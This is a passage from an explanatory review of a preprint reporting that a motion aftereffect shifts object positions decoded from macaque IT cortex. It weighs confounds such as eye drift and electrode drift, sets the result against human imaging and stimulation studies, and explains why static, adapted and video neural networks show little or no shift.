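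The significance tests do little to rule this out. As in the experiment on people, they check only whether the shift is consistent across the 40 pictures. If one heavily weighted site became less active in all the leftward sessions, the decoded positions of nearly all the pictures would move together, and the p-value would be tiny. That p-value would mean that another 40 pictures would probably give a similar result with the same recordings, but not that another monkey would.

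The vertical results provide some reassurance. Changes in the electrodes should not affect horizontal position more than vertical, yet the left-right difference was about four times as large in horizontal position as in vertical. The team's earlier conference poster provides more. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2024), in *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video*, used stripes that moved in four directions and reported that positions decoded from 192 sites moved against the motion (p < 0.0001). Accidental changes are less likely to fit four directions than two. But the poster's abstract gives no separate figures for each direction, and some of the recordings may be the same ones, so it isn't an independent replication.

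Studies in this field commonly use two monkeys, because the surgery and training are demanding and researchers want to use as few animals as possible. With so few, researchers often show the effect in each animal separately. The preprint gives only pooled results for the shift, so one monkey could have produced most of it. Separate figures for each animal could come from the existing recordings. New sessions could also mix the two directions in blocks of a few minutes, with time to recover in between. The adaptation might be weaker, but slow changes in the electrodes would affect both directions about equally.

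### Did the monkeys see the illusion?

The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still and did not report where the objects were, so the study compares position signals in monkeys with mouse clicks made by people. In her statement to the press, first author Elizaveta Yakubovskaya says only that the neural representations "shifted in the same direction" as people's reports. Neuroscience News goes further in its summary, writing that the monkeys' neurons "mirrored this subjective shift".

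Monkeys probably experience something like the illusion, because their visual systems are similar to ours. But if IT represents *perceived* position, as the preprint's title says, the position decoded from it should vary with the animal's perception from trial to trial. An average shift in the right direction supports this claim but doesn't establish it. To test it further, researchers could train monkeys to look at the centre of each object after it disappears. On trials when the monkey looks further left than usual, the position decoded from its IT cortex should also be further left. If the two were unrelated, the signal in IT could be a side effect of adaptation that the animal doesn't use.

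The existing data would allow a rougher version of this test. The left-right difference varied across pictures in both people and monkeys. If IT holds perceived position, the pictures that shifted most for people should also tend to shift most in IT. The team calls the match between the two "qualitative" and doesn't report this comparison. Finding such a relationship would strengthen the case considerably. With only 40 pictures, though, noise might hide a real relationship, so failing to find one would mean little.

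### Could the eyes have moved?

The most important alternative explanation is that the monkeys' eyes drifted with the stripes. If their gaze was still off-centre when the picture appeared, the picture would fall further in the opposite direction on the retina. The decoded position would then shift as the illusion predicts, even if IT only mapped positions on the retina. The absence of a vertical shift doesn't rule this out, because eyes following horizontal motion drift horizontally. The agreement with people's clicks doesn't rule it out either, because those clicks might contain the same error.

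A small slip would be enough. If the pictures were 8° wide, which is one reading of the team's description, the monkeys' 0.84° is really 0.42°, and a slip of about 0.2° to each side would account for it, provided the decoder registered the whole displacement. It probably registered less, because a ridge decoder with a correlation of only 0.60 pulls its estimates towards the middle. The necessary slip is then roughly 0.35° to 0.6° on each side. These figures assume that moving the whole picture on the retina affects IT in the same way as moving the object within the picture, which may not be true. The team required gaze to stay within 1° of the central square and discarded trials when it strayed by more than 2°, so it would have kept trials with slips of half a degree. Slips of that size would also affect IT, given how strongly DiCarlo and Maunsell's neurons responded to small changes near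 the point of gaze.

There are reasons to doubt that the monkeys' gaze slipped in this way. They had practised holding their gaze still and earned water for it, and the blank before each picture gave their eyes a moment to return to the centre. An average slip of half a degree, in opposite directions in the two conditions, would be quite large for trained animals. But this is an assumption, which the team could check because a camera tracked the monkeys' eyes throughout. The preprint doesn't compare gaze after rightward and leftward motion. If average horizontal gaze during the pictures differed by less than a tenth of a degree between the two, eye movements could explain only a small part of the shift. If it differed by more, the team could repeat the analysis on trials in which gaze was the same.

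## Is this where the brain works out perceived position?

The York recordings support the claim that IT activity shifts along with the illusion, but they can't show that IT produces the shift or that behaviour depends on it. Even if neither eye movements nor drifting electrodes caused the shift, IT might only pass on a signal that had already shifted in an earlier area. The team recorded from no other area, so V4 or even V1 could have shifted just as far. Whether or not IT produces the shift, the animal might take the object's position from somewhere else when it looks or reaches. The team didn't disrupt IT to see whether judgments of position changed.

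Yakubovskaya and colleagues call IT "a locus" of coding aligned with perception, but they suspect that later areas transform the signal before it guides behaviour. They suspect this because positions decoded before and after adaptation correlated less well than people's answers did.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because noise alone lowers this correlation, as it does CKA. The most we can expect is roughly

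ceiling = √(reliability before × reliability after)

where reliability is how well each set of positions agrees with itself.

| | Reliability before | Reliability after | Ceiling | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT, rightward motion | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 | about 0.70 |
| IT, leftward motion | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 | about 0.72 |
| People, rightward motion | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| People, leftward motion | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

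The two IT correlations follow from the statistical comparison between IT and the preprint's networks. By these figures, IT falls only a little further below its ceiling than people do, and noise explains most of the mismatch. If the reliabilities describe half of the trials rather than all, the IT ceilings rise to about 0.85 and 0.88, which would leave a real rearrangement to explain. This comparison is weak evidence that later areas transform the signal, though they may well do so.

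### The case for MT

Magnetic pulses from a coil held against the scalp can briefly disrupt the cortex beneath it. Barrett, McGraw and Walsh (2004), in *Motion-sensitive neurones in V5/MT modulate perceived spatial position*, used this method on the same illusion as the York team, applying the pulses immediately after people had watched motion. Pulses over MT greatly reduced the position shift, while pulses over V1 had no effect. The researchers concluded that motion and position information interact in MT. Kohler, Cavanagh and Tse (2017), in *Motion-Induced Position Shifts Activate Early Visual Cortex*, describe a replication in which pulses over MT also abolished people's reaching errors.

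These experiments changed the illusion by interfering with the brain, so they are better evidence of a cause than any recording. But as Kohler and colleagues point out, the pulses may have disrupted the processing of motion rather than the coding of position. If the illusion starts with a false motion signal in MT, removing that signal would remove the shift no matter where the brain represents position. So the magnetic stimulation results don't conflict with the York results. MT could supply the signal, and IT could hold the altered position.

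In 2013, Maus, Fischer and Whitney used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity, to look for activity that matched perceived position. They used the flash-drag illusion, in which nearby motion shifts the apparent position of a brief flash in the direction of the motion. Activity in hMT+, the human counterpart of MT, and in an area called V3A correlated with where people saw the flash, but activity in early visual cortex did not.

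### A trace of the motion in V4

V4 lies between MT and IT, so if IT inherits the illusion from MT, V4 should show some trace of it. Most V4 neurons respond about equally to opposite directions of motion. Tolias, Keliris and colleagues (2005), in *Neurons in macaque area V4 acquire directional tuning after adaptation to motion stimuli*, found that such neurons began to distinguish between directions after adapting to motion. V4 activity therefore depends on the direction of recent motion.

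This alone does not explain a shift in position. Stripes that drift rightward across the whole screen should weaken responses to rightward motion everywhere on it. There is no obvious reason why neurons with receptive fields on the right would lose more activity than those with fields on the left, and the decoded position shifts only if the losses are uneven. Some further step, in V4 or after it, must turn the directional signal into a displacement.

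Sundberg, Fallah and Reynolds (2006) tested position in monkey V4 more directly by flashing an element during a motion sequence. V4 activity shifted along the path of the motion by an amount consistent with human perception. However, the V4 shift didn't shrink under conditions that weakened the illusion for people. Sundberg and colleagues suggested that perceived location depends on position signals combined across several areas. IT might behave the same way, but the York team used only one strength of adapter with its monkeys, so its recordings can't settle this. Repeating them with weaker adapters would show whether the IT shift shrinks when the illusion does.

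### Early, late or gradual?

Fischer, Spotswood and Whitney (2011) studied perceived position without using an illusion. People in a scanner judged which of five positions a flickering patch occupied, and the analysis focused on trials they got wrong. Activity in early visual areas corresponded more closely to the patch's physical position, while activity in hMT+, the lateral occipital complex (an object-selective region) and a region that responds to scenes was more consistent with the perceived position.

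Researchers often compare the lateral occipital complex with monkey IT, so this is probably the closest human precedent for the York result. It also links brain activity to individual mistakes, which the York study doesn't do. But people were choosing an answer during the scan, so activity in late areas might partly reflect the choice, or attention to the chosen place.

Other experiments put the change earlier. Barendregt and colleagues (2015) showed each eye a bar in a slightly different horizontal position, so people saw a single bar behind the screen's fixation plane. V1 activity best matched the bar's positions in the two retinal images, while activity from V2 onwards better matched the combined view. That puts one step from retinal to perceived position just after V1, although merging the two eyes' images may need quite different circuits from combining position with motion.

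Of these studies, the one by Kohler and colleagues pointed to the earliest stage of visual processing. It used an illusion called flash-grab. Seven people watched a disc of light and dark wedges rotate back and forth. A checkerboard flashed for about 83 milliseconds as the disc changed direction, and people saw it shifted by about 12.5° of rotation in the direction of the new motion. The team compared the brain's responses to these illusory shifts with its responses to real shifts of the same size. The responses matched in V1, V2 and V3, most strongly in V1, but not in hMT+ or the parietal cortex.

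This is nearly the reverse of what Maus and colleagues found, although Kohler and colleagues followed their design closely. However, the illusion changed V1 activity only about a fifth as much as a real displacement did. Areas that distinguished real positions poorly also tended to show a weaker match, so hMT+ may have failed to show a match partly because its map of the scene is coarser. The scans also missed the lower part of the temporal lobe, which includes much of the cortex most relevant to the York study.

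### Outside the visual cortex

The most radical proposal comes from the double-drift illusion, in which a striped patch moves up and down while its stripes drift sideways. People see the whole patch travel along a tilted path, which resembles the veering disc that Kwon and colleagues' tracking model predicted. In *Neural Correlates of the Conscious Perception of Visual Location Lie Outside Visual Cortex*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2019) measured an average tilt of about 48° in their first experiment and 39° in their second.

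Researchers trained a computer program to tell a left-tilted illusory path from a right-tilted one using fMRI scans. They then tested it on scans of people watching patches that really moved along the tilted paths people had reported. If a brain area represents the perceived path, the program should still work there, because both kinds of patch appear to move the same way. It worked in regions towards the front of the brain, especially the lateral and medial frontal cortex, but not in V1, V2, V3 or the motion area. People were watching for changes in the patch's contrast and didn't have to report its path, so preparing an answer can't easily explain the frontal result.

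The test resembles the York decoder, which was also trained on real positions before being tested on illusory ones. The team's college, Dartmouth (2019), announced that the switch from physical to perceived path happens "all the way in the frontal areas". If that were true of vision in general, it would be hard to reconcile with a shift in IT. But the paper limits the conclusion to "this particular type of stimulus".

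In *Brain representations of motion and position in the double-drift illusion*, Steinberg, Roth and colleagues (2024) dispute even the limited version. They object that the regions where decoding succeeded changed between Liu's two experiments, even though both used the same illusory stimuli. In their own experiment, people followed a moving dot with their eyes, which kept the patch in the same place on the retina. They could decode whether the illusion tilted left or right from only one of the visual areas they tested, hMT+. They repeated this result in new participants. Decoding failed, as it should, when the stripes moved but the patch stayed still.

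The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. When Liu and colleagues pooled their two experiments, they too could tell the illusory paths apart by activity patterns in the motion area. But they couldn't match those patterns to the ones for real tilted paths. Steinberg and colleagues didn't attempt that match, and they scanned only the back half of the brain, so their study doesn't test the frontal result.

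*Neural basis of perceived position in the frame effect*, a conference abstract by Choe, Si and colleagues (2026), reports a study of a different illusion. Two dots flash in turn, one directly above the other, while a surrounding frame moves left and right in step with them, making the dots seem to lie along a slant. Activity patterns in early visual cortex distinguished real slants, but didn't carry over between real and illusory ones. Patterns did carry over in upper occipital and occipitoparietal regions, and most strongly further forward, in the anterior cingulate, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the front tip of the temporal lobe.

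This supports Liu and colleagues but weakens the idea that perceived position first appears outside visual cortex, since some of the successful regions are visual areas. Behavioural evidence also points to a fairly early origin. In *Flashed Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff Virtual Illusions*, Anstis and Cavanagh (2021) used a moving frame to make flashed lines appear displaced, so that they formed the figures of two classic geometric illusions. People then saw those illusions, so the frame must act before the stage that produces them. If that stage is in visual cortex, a frontal origin for the frame effect is hard to defend.

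### Why the answers differ

Patrick Cavanagh and Peter Tse co-authored the flash-grab, double-drift and frame studies, which trace perceived position to areas ranging from V1 to the frontal lobes. Differences between laboratories are therefore unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results, and differences between the illusions probably matter.

One difference is how long the error takes to build. In the flash-grab illusion the brain combines motion over about 90 milliseconds, whereas in double-drift the error can grow for a second or more. Liu and colleagues argue that cells in early visual areas can't add up signals for that long, so a later area must store the growing error. The aftereffect doesn't need such a store, because it builds over seconds before the picture appears and suppressed neurons can preserve it until then. Frontal areas could therefore be essential for double-drift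 but contribute little to the York illusion.

Attention may also differ. For some motion illusions, including flash-drag, quick eye movements land where people see the target. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention also shifts to this perceived position, and that signals from attention areas then alter activity in early visual cortex. This feedback could make V1 activity match the perceived position even if V1 doesn't produce the perception. fMRI is poor at separating feedback from neurons' first responses because blood flow changes over seconds, and Kohler and colleagues averaged over 12-second blocks. The York team counted spikes within 170 milliseconds of the picture's appearance, which leaves less time for feedback but doesn't exclude it.

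Failures to find perceived position are also weaker evidence than successes. Each measurement in the flash-grab scans averaged activity across a 3-millimetre cube of tissue, which would hide a shift confined to scattered neurons. Electrodes can detect such a shift, but only where they are placed.

Different behaviours may use different position signals. According to *Apparent Motion Is Computed in Perceptual Coordinates*, quick eye movements to the double-drift patch go to its physical location at short delays and increasingly to its perceived location at longer delays. *Smooth pursuit operates over perceived not physical positions of the double-drift stimulus* reports that slower eye movements that follow the patch track its perceived position. If the aftereffect works similarly, IT could guide a person's mouse click but have little influence on a fast glance. An experiment that asks monkeys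 to look where an object was should therefore make them wait before they look.

### Three routes into IT

Yakubovskaya and colleagues propose three ways the shift could arise in IT. IT could inherit the shift from MT through V4, if weakened inputs change the balance of IT receptive fields. Connections among IT neurons could produce it locally. Or higher areas, such as the prefrontal or parietal cortex, could send back signals that reflect what the animal expects to see.

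Inheritance has the most support, because of the magnetic stimulation results and the directional tuning in V4. The chain may start before MT, however. Kohn and Movshon (2003) found that adaptation weakened an MT neuron's responses only in the adapted part of its receptive field. If the neuron itself had adapted, it should have responded less across its whole field, so the weakening probably happens in the cells that feed it. V1 is the obvious candidate, although magnetic pulses over V1 didn't reduce the illusion, perhaps because adaptation there survives a brief pulse.

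The local route is harder to isolate because IT neurons constantly receive input from elsewhere. *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT* (2026), a conference abstract, describes one way around this. The researchers made IT neurons sensitive to light and activated them directly with 200-millisecond light pulses. They fitted a model of each neuron's own adaptation to its responses to pictures, then checked whether the same model predicted its responses to the pulses. Where the prediction fails, connections with other neurons are a likely reason. Using this method after an animal has viewed moving stripes could help show how much of the change arises inside IT.

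Yakubovskaya and colleagues also suggest temporarily silencing MT or V4 during adaptation, and recording from IT and MT or V4 at the same time. The two work best together, as the likely results show:

| If the shift in IT comes from | Position decoded from V4 | IT shift with MT silenced | IT shift with higher areas silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT, through V4 | already shifted | disappears | remains |
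| connections within IT | shifted little or not at all | probably disappears | remains |
| higher areas | shifted late, if at all | may disappear | disappears |

Silencing MT would test whether the illusion depends on it, but it wouldn't identify the route, because IT would need information about the direction of motion even if it produced the displacement itself. Comparing IT with V4 would be more informative. If the position decoded from V4 shifts as far as the one decoded from IT, and shifts earlier, IT probably inherits the shift. Silencing V4 would be harder to interpret, since it removes much of IT's input. Researchers would first have to check that, with V4 silenced, they could still decode position from IT when no adapter was shown.

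The team could get a hint sooner by dividing the 100-millisecond window in its existing recordings to see whether the shift is present in the earliest IT spikes or develops later. An immediate shift would be evidence against feedback triggered by the picture, but not against feedback that altered IT while the stripes were still moving. Shorter windows contain fewer spikes, so the result might be too noisy to use.

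To find out whether monkeys use the signal in IT to judge position, researchers would have to change that signal while a monkey reports positions. Sites with positive horizontal weights push the decoder's estimate to the right, so silencing a group of them should move the decoded position left. If the monkey's reports also moved left, IT would be contributing to the judgment. If the reports didn't change, the monkey would probably be getting the position from another area, or combining IT's signals differently from the decoder.

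## Could networks that see one image at a time have shown the illusion?

Networks that see one image at a time could not have shown the illusion on their own, because stripes shown before a picture can't affect how they process it. Seven of the nine networks in the York study are static in this way, as Yakubovskaya and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint. They tried adding adaptation to static networks in two ways. Making the units' responses fade at random rates produced almost no shift. Imposing a change measured in monkey IT did produce one, but the networks had not generated that change themselves.

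The seven networks date from 2012 to 2021, going by the papers that the preprint cites for them:

| Network | Year | Design | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | convolutional | naming objects |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | convolutional, 16 layers | naming objects |
| ResNet-18 | 2016 | convolutional, 18 layers | naming objects |
| ResNet-50 SSL | 2018 | convolutional, 50 layers | sorting unlabelled photographs into groups |
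| Robust ResNet-50 | 2019 | convolutional, 50 layers | naming objects despite alterations meant to mislead it |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 2020 | convolutional, 50 layers | matching altered copies of the same unlabelled photograph |
| ViT-L32 | 2021 | transformer | naming objects |

All of them were trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. None was trained to report positions, but position can be decoded accurately from several of them. Positions decoded from VGG-16 correlate with pixel positions at 0.84 horizontally and 0.87 vertically, slightly better than ResNet-18 and well above the figures for monkey IT. For pictures spread out like the 40 test pictures, a correlation of 0.84 means a typical horizontal error of about 0.7°, compared with about 1° for IT. The network supplies tens of thousands of noise-free features, while the electrodes sampled a few hundred noisy sites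 at most, so these figures don't show that VGG-16 represents position better than a monkey's brain does.

These networks preserve position because they keep their features in a coarse map of the picture. The transformer, for example, divides each picture into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and holds 1,024 numbers for each patch. When a bear moves from the left of the picture to the right, it affects the numbers in different patches, and a weighted sum of the numbers can detect the move. The grid is fixed to the edges of the picture, so it records pixel position.

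### The same picture gives the same answer

A static network is a fixed function of the current image. Once training is over, its weights don't change, and every feature depends only on those weights and the pixels. For a decoder fitted to the features, this means

decoded position = decoder(network(picture))

The formula has no term for what came before the picture, so the left-right difference is exactly zero. Likewise, a pocket calculator gives the same answer to 7 × 8 whatever it calculated before.

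Yakubovskaya and colleagues write that models that see one image at a time should, "by design, predict identical object positions before and after adaptation". The result therefore can't be used to judge how good these seven networks are. A newer static network with a thousand times as many units and far better training would also score exactly zero.

The press coverage is misleading. Neuroscience News reports that the team tested standard networks "on the identical paradigm" and found no adaptation. A researcher could run the stripes through AlexNet frame by frame before showing it the bear, but the network would keep no information from the stripes, so they couldn't affect its response to the bear.

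If the shift in the monkeys is real, no static network can be a complete model of IT, however well it predicts IT's responses to still pictures. But that conclusion follows from the monkey recordings and the definition of a static network, so nobody had to run the networks to reach it.

### Making the responses fade

The team's first addition imitates the suppression that the stripes caused in IT. Each network unit's response fades according to

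*y* = *C* × e^(−*t*/τ)

where *C* is the unit's initial response, *t* is the time since the stripes began, and τ sets how slowly the response fades. The team estimated τ separately for each IT neuron and each direction of motion. One example neuron had a τ of 1,798 milliseconds for rightward stripes and 1,994 for leftward ones. The formula gives these results:

| Time since stripes began | Response left, rightward stripes | Response left, leftward stripes |
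|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 1 second | 57% | 61% |
| 2 seconds | 33% | 37% |
| 3 seconds | 19% | 22% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the team fitted the curves to only the first second of each neuron's response. The formula also approaches zero, whereas a real neuron's response might level off well above it. So the simulated suppression may be stronger than the actual suppression in the monkeys.

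The networks never processed any stripes in this experiment. The team took each unit's stored response to a test picture, treated it as *C*, and shrank it. They drew each unit's τ at random from a bell curve fitted to the values from IT. They then read the object's position from the shrunken responses with a decoder fitted to the original ones, and repeated the whole procedure 30 times.

The preprint gives the results for five of the seven static networks:

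| | Left-right difference | Standard deviation across pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.00022° | 0.0011° |
| VGG-16 | +0.00058° | 0.00077° |
| ResNet-18 | +0.0018° | 0.00080° |
| ViT-L32 | +0.00032° | 0.00045° |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | +0.0012° | 0.00075° |
| People | +0.33° | 0.23° |
| Monkey IT | +0.84° | 0.84° |

Even the largest of the five differences, ResNet-18's 0.0018°, is only about a thirty-fifth of a pixel. The difference in people is more than 180 times as large. Yakubovskaya and colleagues had already reported in their 2024 poster that a ResNet-50 showed no bias when they scaled its activity to mimic fatigue.

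Four of the five differences are positive, and they're consistent enough across the 40 pictures that an ordinary significance test would distinguish them from zero, but they aren't a faint version of the illusion. All the pictures go through the same units, so if a random draw weakens some influential units more in the rightward condition, the decoded positions of nearly all the pictures shift together. A slight difference in average τ between the two directions could have a similar effect.

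### Why random losses don't produce a shift

In the three-unit example from earlier, the decoded position is 0.25 × A − 0.25 × B, so taking the same number of spikes from both units leaves it unchanged. The fading formula instead takes a *share* of each response, which can change the position.

For an object one degree right of centre, A = 12 and B = 8. If both keep 19% of their activity, they fall to about 2.3 and 1.5, and the decoded position drops from 1° to 0.19°. For an object one degree left of centre, the decoded position moves from −1° to −0.19°. Equal fading therefore shifts every decoded position towards the centre, but it doesn't shift them as a group to the left or right.

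Unequal fading can move an object sideways. For an object at the centre, both units start at 10:

| A keeps | B keeps | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 19% | 0° |
| 22% | 19% | 0.075° right |
| 19% | 22% | 0.075° left |

When τ is drawn at random, the second and third rows are equally likely, so the average over many draws is zero. With tens of thousands of units, most of the errors cancel within a single draw.

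For any number of units, the rule is

left-right difference = sum over units of [weight × response × (share kept after leftward stripes − share kept after rightward stripes)]

To produce the illusion, units that push the estimate right must keep more of their activity after leftward stripes than after rightward ones, and units that push it left must do the reverse. A random draw doesn't depend on a unit's weight, so it could create this pattern only by chance. The near-zero result was therefore almost as predictable as the exact zero from the unmodified networks.

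Yakubovskaya and colleagues conclude in their results that suppression alone "cannot explain" the shift. That goes too far, because they tested only suppression assigned to units at random. In their discussion, they write that the way adaptation is structured across the population matters, which is closer to what the experiment supports.

The researchers could test structured suppression with the data they already have. For each IT site, the recordings provide a decoder weight and, where the curves fit well enough, a τ for each direction. If suppression explains the shift, responses at sites that push the decoded position to the right should tend to fade faster during rightward stripes than during leftward ones. If the weights and fading rates are unrelated, the case against suppression would be much stronger than it is now.

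The preprint also reports that the simulated fading reproduced another feature of the monkey data. As the team lengthened the simulated adaptation, positions decoded before and after it agreed less and less, until the correlation averaged 0.69 horizontally, close to the figure for IT. But the causes may be quite different. In IT, noise in the recordings accounts for most of the loss of agreement. In the networks, independent noise can't be the main cause. If it were, the leftward and rightward estimates for a single picture would usually differ by a sizeable fraction of the spread in decoded positions. Averaging over 30 repeats would shrink those differences only about fivefold, yet they are around a thousandth of a degree. The general loss of activity, which is nearly the same in both conditions, is a more likely cause. (Each decoder adds a constant to its weighted sum, and the constant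 doesn't fade with the activity, so it can come to dominate the estimate.)

### Suppression that depends on the stimulus

Suppression can produce aftereffects in a network when it depends on what each unit has responded to. Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020), in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, added a running record of recent activity to nearly every unit in AlexNet. At each time step,

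suppression now = 0.96 × previous suppression + 0.04 × previous response

response now = input − 0.7 × suppression now

with any negative response set to zero. AlexNet's weights stayed as they were, but the network was no longer static, because its response to a picture now depended on earlier ones.

Suppose two units would each respond to the test picture at 10, and the adapter excites only one of them, also at 10. After 100 steps of the adapter, that unit's response and suppression have both settled at 5.9. Over ten steps of blank screen, the suppression falls to 3.9. When the test picture appears, the unit responds at 10 − 0.7 × 3.9, or about 7.3, while the unit that the adapter didn't excite still responds at 10. In the York simulation, by contrast, a unit that never responds to stripes could lose as much as one that responds strongly to them.

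Vinken and colleagues tested their network with faces that changed gradually from an average man's to an average woman's. After people look at a male face, other faces look more female to them. The researchers trained a classifier on the network's responses without adaptation, then applied it unchanged after the network had processed a male face, much as the York team did with its decoder. In one of the last layers, the dividing line between male and female moved about 30 percentage points towards male, so the classifier treated a face only 20% of the way from male to female as neutral. Processing a neutral face first didn't move the line, which also matches human perception. The network showed a similar aftereffect for tilted stripes. All units had the same two constants, which the researchers did not tune separately for each of these experiments.

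Adaptation had changed both how strongly units responded and which faces they preferred. When Vinken and colleagues kept only the changes in strength, the dividing line moved even further. Weakening units can therefore bias a fixed decoder on its own, as long as the adapter determines which units weaken most. So the York simulation most likely failed because it assigned τ at random, not because it used suppression.

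The York team cites this work for its use of an exponential curve, but the team's simulation does not tie a unit's suppression to that unit's own past activity. Other researchers have kept this link. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* builds on the same equations. *Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation* compares several ways of adding adaptation to networks. Mechanisms of this kind best matched the improvement in people's object recognition after they had adapted to a noise pattern.

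Networks can also acquire suppression through training. Vinken and colleagues trained small networks to recognise doodles hidden in visual noise, after first showing them the noise alone. The networks learned both the strength and the sign of the effect, so past activity could have boosted later responses instead of suppressing them. They learned suppression, and recognised 97.9% of the doodles, compared with 74.8% for networks unaffected by past activity. People also recognised the doodles better after seeing the same noise. This is a benefit of adaptation, but it doesn't show that misplacing objects is useful.

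### Would it have worked for motion?

Suppression like this probably would not have given AlexNet the York illusion. Face gender and tilt are visible in a single still picture, so AlexNet already has units that respond more to male faces than to female ones, or to one tilt than to another. The adapter excites some of these units more than others, so the suppression is uneven.

A still picture doesn't show which way stripes are drifting, because leftward and rightward drift consist of the same frames in opposite orders. AlexNet processes each frame separately, so over several full cycles a unit receives almost the same total input from either direction. Its suppression would then be about the same after both, and the left-right difference would stay close to zero. Frame order might still make a small difference, because recent frames affect the suppression more than older ones, but there is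 no obvious reason for it to shift objects in the correct direction.

A fairer test of suppression in these networks would probably give the same null result as the York study, though for a different reason from the one given in the preprint. Suppression could produce the illusion only if some units responded more to one direction of motion than to the other, as neurons in MT do. Detecting direction requires comparing frames, which static networks can't do.

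### A change taken from the monkeys

The team's second addition skips the question of mechanism. It takes the change that adaptation caused in the monkeys' IT activity and imposes it on a network's features. The preprint calls this "neuralization"; a plainer name is the IT-derived transformation. For each test picture it has four steps:

1. Start with the network's features for the picture, and predict from them how IT would respond without any stripes beforehand.
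2. Turn that prediction into the response expected after rightward or leftward stripes, using the relationship between unadapted and adapted activity in the recordings.
3. Convert the adapted IT response back into network features.
4. Read the object's position from the new features, using the decoder fitted to the network's original ones.

The conversions rely on partial least squares, a form of regression that suits data with far more features than pictures. It finds a few combinations of features that vary together with combinations of neural responses, and predicts from those alone. The team used eight such combinations. They split the 40 pictures into 20 pairs and tested the conversions on each pair after fitting them to the other 38 pictures. This guards against conversions that work only on the pictures used to fit them.

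The team applied the transformation to VGG-16, ResNet-18 and SimCLR ResNet-50. In all three, the rightward version moved decoded positions to the left and the leftward version moved them to the right, as in the illusion. The preprint shows this in scatterplots but gives no average shift for any of them, so readers can't tell whether the shifts are closer in size to people's third of a degree or to the monkeys' 0.84°.

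### Whose shift is it?

Yakubovskaya and colleagues call the transformation "sufficient" to reproduce the effect, and note that they engineered it from outside and that the networks have no mechanism for generating it themselves. This caveat is fair, but the experiment proves even less than it seems to.

The third step uses weighted sums to convert IT activity into features, and the fourth uses another to convert features into a position. Because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, the two steps together amount to another linear decoder that reads position from IT activity. The main monkey experiment had already shown that this kind of decoder gives shifted positions after adaptation. The transformation repeats that finding less directly, using predicted IT responses instead of recorded ones.

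The same three steps could be run with a spreadsheet in place of the network. The spreadsheet would list the object's true horizontal and vertical position in each picture, and these two numbers would serve as the "features". The first step would predict IT activity from the two numbers, the second would apply the monkeys' adaptation, and the third would estimate the two numbers from the adapted activity. If the monkeys' decoded positions shifted, these estimates should shift too, but that would not mean the spreadsheet had come close to seeing an illusion.

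Whether the transformation works also depends on how the team fitted the third step. If they had fitted it to adapted IT activity and the original features, it would have learned to undo the shift, just as a new decoder fitted after adaptation would have. The preprint doesn't specify which activity they used, but it was presumably the unadapted activity, since the shift remained.

The experiment could still have failed. Eight combinations might not have carried enough information about position, or passing through IT might have destroyed the information the network's decoder relied on. The second risk was real because, as Kar's laboratory has shown, the mapping between networks and brains is asymmetric. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) divide a network's units into "common" ones, which it shares with IT, and "unique" ones, which it does not. Converting IT activity back to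 features should recover the common units much better than the unique ones. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also notes that a mapping from one set of responses to another may have no exact inverse, and recommends testing models in both directions.

The features that come out of the third step are therefore an incomplete copy of the ones that went in, even without adaptation. This matters little for the left-right difference, because the leftward and rightward versions go through the same conversions. But it could distort comparisons between the transformed features and the originals. A better baseline would convert the features to IT and back without the adaptation step.

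So the position information that VGG-16 and the other two networks share with IT is preserved through the round trip, and adaptation shifts it in the expected direction. The preprint concludes that existing feature spaces are "capable of representing such shifts". That is true but was never much in doubt, because a network that can represent a bear at many positions can also represent one a third of a degree further left. A researcher could get those features by moving the bear five pixels.

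A harder test would check whether the transformed networks predict which pictures shifted most for people better than the spreadsheet of true positions does. If they did, the networks' features would add information about the illusion that position alone doesn't provide. The team could also build the transformation from one monkey's recordings and compare its predictions with the other monkey's shifts. Either test might be inconclusive with so few pictures, but the networks could fail it, which was hardly possible in the published experiment.

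## Why did networks that process time show almost no shift?

Only SlowFast and ConvRNN, of the networks in the York study, could have shown the illusion on their own, because stripes shown before a picture can affect how they process it. In the preprint, neither network's shift is more than a small fraction of the one people report, though SlowFast's isn't quite zero.

### What the two networks do with time

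SlowFast identifies the action in a short video. In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) observed that a waving hand remains a hand throughout the wave. A network can therefore recognize objects from occasional frames, but it needs closely spaced frames to follow their movement. SlowFast does this with two streams that process the same clip at different rates. In the York team's version, the slow stream takes 8 frames from the clip and the fast stream takes 32. The fast stream computes far fewer features per frame and passes its results to the slow stream at four points.

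In the last two stages of the slow stream, some layers also combine each frame with the ones just before and after it. The published design has nine such layers in a row, so by the end the features for the eighth frame can contain information from the first. Information about the stripes can therefore reach the picture's features through both these layers and the fast stream.

The York team showed SlowFast three seconds of drifting stripes followed by a tenth of a second of the test picture. The team then estimated the object's position from the last stage of the slow stream, using decoders fitted to clips without stripes.

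ConvRNN is a recurrent network, which means that its units keep a running state from one time step to the next. Some later layers also send signals back to earlier ones. The team used a version from 2022, whose design goes back to Nayebi, Bear and colleagues (2018), in *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System*. They wanted a network whose activity changes over tens of milliseconds as the visual cortex's does, so each time step stands for about 10 milliseconds. The simplest version they tried follows the rule

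state now = input from other layers + τ × previous state

where τ is a number that the network learns. (It isn't the τ of the fading formula, which was a duration.) If τ is 0.9, 28% of a trace is left after 12 steps without further input. If τ is 0.5, only 0.02% is left. The version in the York study has a more elaborate rule, in which the state also controls how much new input gets through, so no single number gives the length of its memory.

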